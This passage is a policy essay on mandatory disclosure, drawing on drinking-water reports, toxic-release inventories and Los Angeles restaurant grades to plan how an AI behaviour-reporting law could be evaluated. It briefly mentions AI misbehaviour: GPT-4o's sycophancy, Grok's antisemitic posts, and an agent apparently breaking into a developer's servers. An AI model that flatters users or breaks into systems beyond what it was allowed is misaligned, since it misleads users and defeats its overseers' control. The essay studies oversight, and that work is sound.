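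People are more likely to use information that reaches them while they are choosing. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a test of this with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others, and a prominent alert reduced them by a further 9%. An AI developer could show its reported figures in the menu where users pick a model.

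A reporting requirement may also work because officials use the data. US banks must disclose their home loans by borrowers' race, gender and income. Advocacy groups use the data to negotiate with banks, and regulators consider them when a bank wants to merge. Fung and colleagues found that banks give these reactions little attention day to day but a great deal before a merger. A government could create similar pressure on AI suppliers by requiring its own buyers to consult the behaviour figures before signing a contract.

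### Water utilities that had to tell their customers

The best evidence that disclosure works comes from drinking water reports. In 1996 Congress required US water utilities to produce annual quality reports, starting with violations in 1998. Utilities with up to 500 customers only had to provide the report on request. Those with 501 to 9,999 had to publish it, for example in a newspaper, and those with at least 10,000 had to mail it to customers. Those with at least 100,000 also had to post it online. Because the requirements depended on size, researchers could compare utilities on either side of each threshold.

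Bennear and Olmstead's *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008) covers 517 drinking water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The larger utilities that had to mail their reports reduced total violations by 30% to 44%. Severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%, according to Fung, Graham and Weil's Transparency Policy Project.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the work to 46,900 systems across the country. They matched each utility above the 500-customer threshold with a similar one below it. After the rule began, average health violations fell by 0.023 a year among the larger utilities and rose by about 0.016 among the smaller ones. The difference, 0.039, is the estimated effect, about a third of the larger utilities' average of 0.119. The effect appeared in the first year and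 lasted through the fourth, when the data end.

This method, called difference in differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Baker and colleagues checked this by pretending that the rule had started in each year from 1994 to 1997, and found no significant effect for any of those years. Their result still calls for caution, because they no longer found an effect in their preferred analysis when they left out utilities with more than 10,000 customers. States also passed on only about 76% of health violations to the federal database, and earlier research had found that some utilities sampled their water strategically to avoid detecting violations.

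For AI, how the rule worked matters as much as the size of its effect. Most of these utilities are local monopolies, so unhappy customers can't leave. Nationally, mailing the report had no consistent extra effect, and utilities' responses did not clearly depend on their customers' income, race or politics. Baker and colleagues therefore think managers probably learned from producing the reports and improved their own processes, with little pressure from readers. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) note in *Targeting Transparency* that chemical companies similarly cut toxic pollution before the public or press had reacted. AI developers might also improve without losing any customers, although those that already measure a behaviour closely have less to learn from reporting it.

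The water utilities had already been reporting their violations to the government for years, and violations fell further once customers could see them. This counts against proposals to send AI behaviour figures only to a regulator, though not conclusively, because compiling an annual report may have helped as much as publishing it.

### Factories that reported less pollution

A 1986 law requires US factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Some executives promised cuts of up to 90% as soon as the requirement took effect. Between 1988 and 1995, reported releases fell by 46%.

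Some of that fall was probably not real. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared factories' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match drops in the monitor readings. It also tested the reported numbers against Benford's law, which says that in many large sets of measurements, about 30% of numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests that factories were not estimating those releases accurately.

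Reporting thresholds also created false improvements, according to *What Do We Really Know* (2008). Factories that used less than a set amount of a chemical did not have to report their releases of it. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds. A factory cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900, and its releases fall from 800 pounds to 750. Because it stops reporting, its reported releases fall by 800 pounds, but its real releases fall by only 50. An AI law that exempts products with few users would have the same problem whenever a product's user count fell below the limit.

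Other policies also affected toxic releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* attributes significant changes to a 1990 federal pollution-prevention law and to state programmes. It also found that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators could verify them, so better checking can make a company look worse. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) suggests that lead reporting became more accurate after a rule change in 2001, so comparisons across that date mix changes in pollution with changes in accuracy.

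False figures can also waste readers' effort. Numbers in a polluter's own report suggested a hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland. ProPublica sent a reporter to investigate, but the hot spot turned out not to exist.

The factories probably reduced their pollution, but nobody can say with much confidence how much of the reduction came from disclosure. According to a research grant summary on Grantome, this is because researchers lack good data from before the rule and a suitable comparison group.

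### The restaurant grades of Los Angeles

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades of A, B or C to display at the entrance. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) compared hospital admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, using other digestive illnesses as a second comparison. They estimated that the grades cut admissions by 20%. They also found that inspection scores rose and that customers paid attention to hygiene.

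The study became the model case for simple disclosure. Fung and colleagues relied on it when they rated restaurant grades as one of three highly effective policies among the eight they assessed in detail. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, later adopted grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

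Ho and colleagues accepted the finding until they designed a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county. They found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness vary so much by chance that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect in their trial. To find out why the Los Angeles result had looked so clear, they collected hospital records for 1983 to 2009 and salmonella reports going back to 1964. The table shows reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles and in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

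| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, linked to contaminated eggs, struck the south of the state in the mid-1990s and was fading when Los Angeles introduced its restaurant grades. Northern California had no such outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the whole state made the grades look successful. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy, and found the same "effect". The benefit disappeared when they compared Los Angeles with that region instead and let food-borne and other digestive illnesses follow separate trends there.

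In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. They agreed that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene there too. Restaurant chains, for example, might have raised standards at all their branches. But this explanation fits the table poorly. Cases had been falling in both counties before 1998, and that year they fell by 41% in Orange County and only 20% in Los Angeles. The end of the outbreak is a much simpler explanation.

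Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the better methods lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial benefit, so the grades may still have prevented illness. They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers. There is still evidence that the grades changed what restaurants and diners did, but nobody knows whether fewer people fell ill.

An AI law could easily produce the same illusion, because legislators often act after a scandal, when behaviour is at its worst. Suppose a state had required sycophancy reports from May 2025 and compared the results with those from the last week of April. The law would have appeared to work, even though OpenAI had already begun withdrawing the faulty version of GPT-4o before it took effect.

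The re-examination also took nearly 15 years to arrive, partly because hospital data are hard to obtain, and by then many governments had copied the policy. In *Fudging the nudge*, an earlier study of restaurant grades, Ho (2012) called for "transparency about transparency", meaning that governments should release the detailed data outsiders need to judge a disclosure scheme. An AI law could require this from the start, with access controls for anything private.

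### Planning the evaluation before the rule starts

The regulator needs a baseline of at least a year of figures from before the first public report. Companies may start improving as soon as a bill looks likely to pass, so the baseline should begin before then if possible. Unlike a water utility, an AI developer can run new tests on old versions later if it has kept the models, prompts and filters, as OpenAI did with its August 2025 model. A law could require developers to preserve these versions from the day a legislator introduces the bill.

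It is hard to measure the effect of an AI reporting law by comparing companies or products just above its threshold with those just below it, because few AI developers are near SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million. This kind of comparison worked for water because there were thousands of small and medium-sized utilities. AI developers below the threshold may also have weaker models and different users. Some may publish voluntarily, which would make the rule look less effective than it is.

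Suppose a law covers six companies, an evaluator compares them with six others, and the percentage change in bad replies varies between companies with a standard deviation of 25 points. If the law cuts bad replies by a third, as in the water study, the evaluator has only about an even chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. An 80% chance would require about 20 companies in total. An evaluation of a real AI law would therefore probably be inconclusive even if the law worked well.

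A regulator could get more evidence from the same few companies by phasing in publication. It might choose ten behaviours, measure all of them confidentially from the start, and pick five at random to publish in the first year. Comparing the two groups would directly test whether publication adds anything to confidential reporting. Six companies would provide 60 series, though these would be worth less than 60 independent observations because one new training method can change many behaviours at once. The drawback is that the public would wait another year for half the figures.

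The evaluator would also have to measure the change in published and unpublished behaviours separately. If a company moved staff from the unpublished behaviours to the published ones, the published ones might get 10% better and the unpublished ones 10% worse. The 20-point gap would look like a success, although the company had only shifted problems from one group to the other.

Checking AI developers' figures requires measurements that the developers don't produce, just as checking the toxic-release figures required air monitors. An outside laboratory could run the same hidden tests on products that the requirement covers and products that it doesn't. Researchers could grade sessions that users choose to share, and hospitals or crisis services could record cases in which a chatbot played a part. As the surgical report cards showed, the evaluation must also follow people whom the product turns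 away.

A review three years after the first report would be reasonable, since that allows for 12 quarterly reports and the water rule had its full effect well within that time. The law should name the evaluator and set the criteria before anyone sees a result. Otherwise supporters and opponents will each pick the figures that suit them. The table gives one way to interpret the results.

| Developers' own figures | Independent measures | Likely explanation | Response |
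|---|---|---|---|
| Improve | Improve more for covered products | The rule is probably helping | Keep it |
| Improve | Don't improve | Gaming, or unrepresentative samples | Strengthen the checks |
| Improve | Improve equally for all products | Better technology, or uncovered companies copying covered ones | Keep the figures that people use |
| Don't improve | Don't improve | The chain has broken somewhere | Find the break, then redesign or repeal |

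Because the result is so likely to be inconclusive, legislators should also decide in advance how they will respond if it is. A sensible default is to keep the figures that cost little to produce or that someone demonstrably uses, and drop the rest. If a behaviour still causes serious harm after three years of reporting, a direct rule may work better. Weil and colleagues make this point about mercury in food, where a ban protects people who would never read a label.

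### Evidence that a few companies can provide

With so few companies, much of the evidence will have to come from individual cases.

One useful measure is the time between a change in behaviour and its public discovery. GPT-4o's sycophancy was clear within about three days, and Grok's antisemitic posts within hours. Less visible problems take much longer to discover; Anthropic didn't find its January 2026 break-in until August. A reporting rule can't do much about failures that everyone notices at once, so the evaluator should check whether less visible ones are being discovered sooner.

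Discovery times are misleading if they leave out changes that nobody discovered, because a scheme that missed most changes but caught a few quickly would look excellent. To find the missed changes, the evaluator could rerun a standard set of tests each year on every version the developer has preserved. If a change showed up in the tests but had never become public, it would count as undiscovered, and the evaluator would keep counting the delay.

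The evaluator can also look for documented decisions that used the figures, such as a school choosing a different chatbot, a regulator inspecting one company before another, or a developer postponing a launch. Each case needs a document written at the time that names the figure and shows what would probably have happened without it, because people asked years later will tend to exaggerate how much they relied on the reports. The water study suggests looking especially closely inside the companies. Developers won't always volunteer that a bad number delayed a product, but embedded evaluators could see the records.

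Finally, the evaluator can count the serious problems that outsiders found first and record how they found each one. The count alone is ambiguous, since it could rise because outsiders had better information or because the developer had stopped looking. The rule has helped if researchers notice an odd figure in a report and trace it to a fault. But if a company learns of a fault because an agent has broken into its servers, it got no warning from the developer or its reports. A good rule should lead to more discoveries of the first kind and fewer of the second. There may be only a few of either in a year, so the evaluator should publish an account of each one along with the count.
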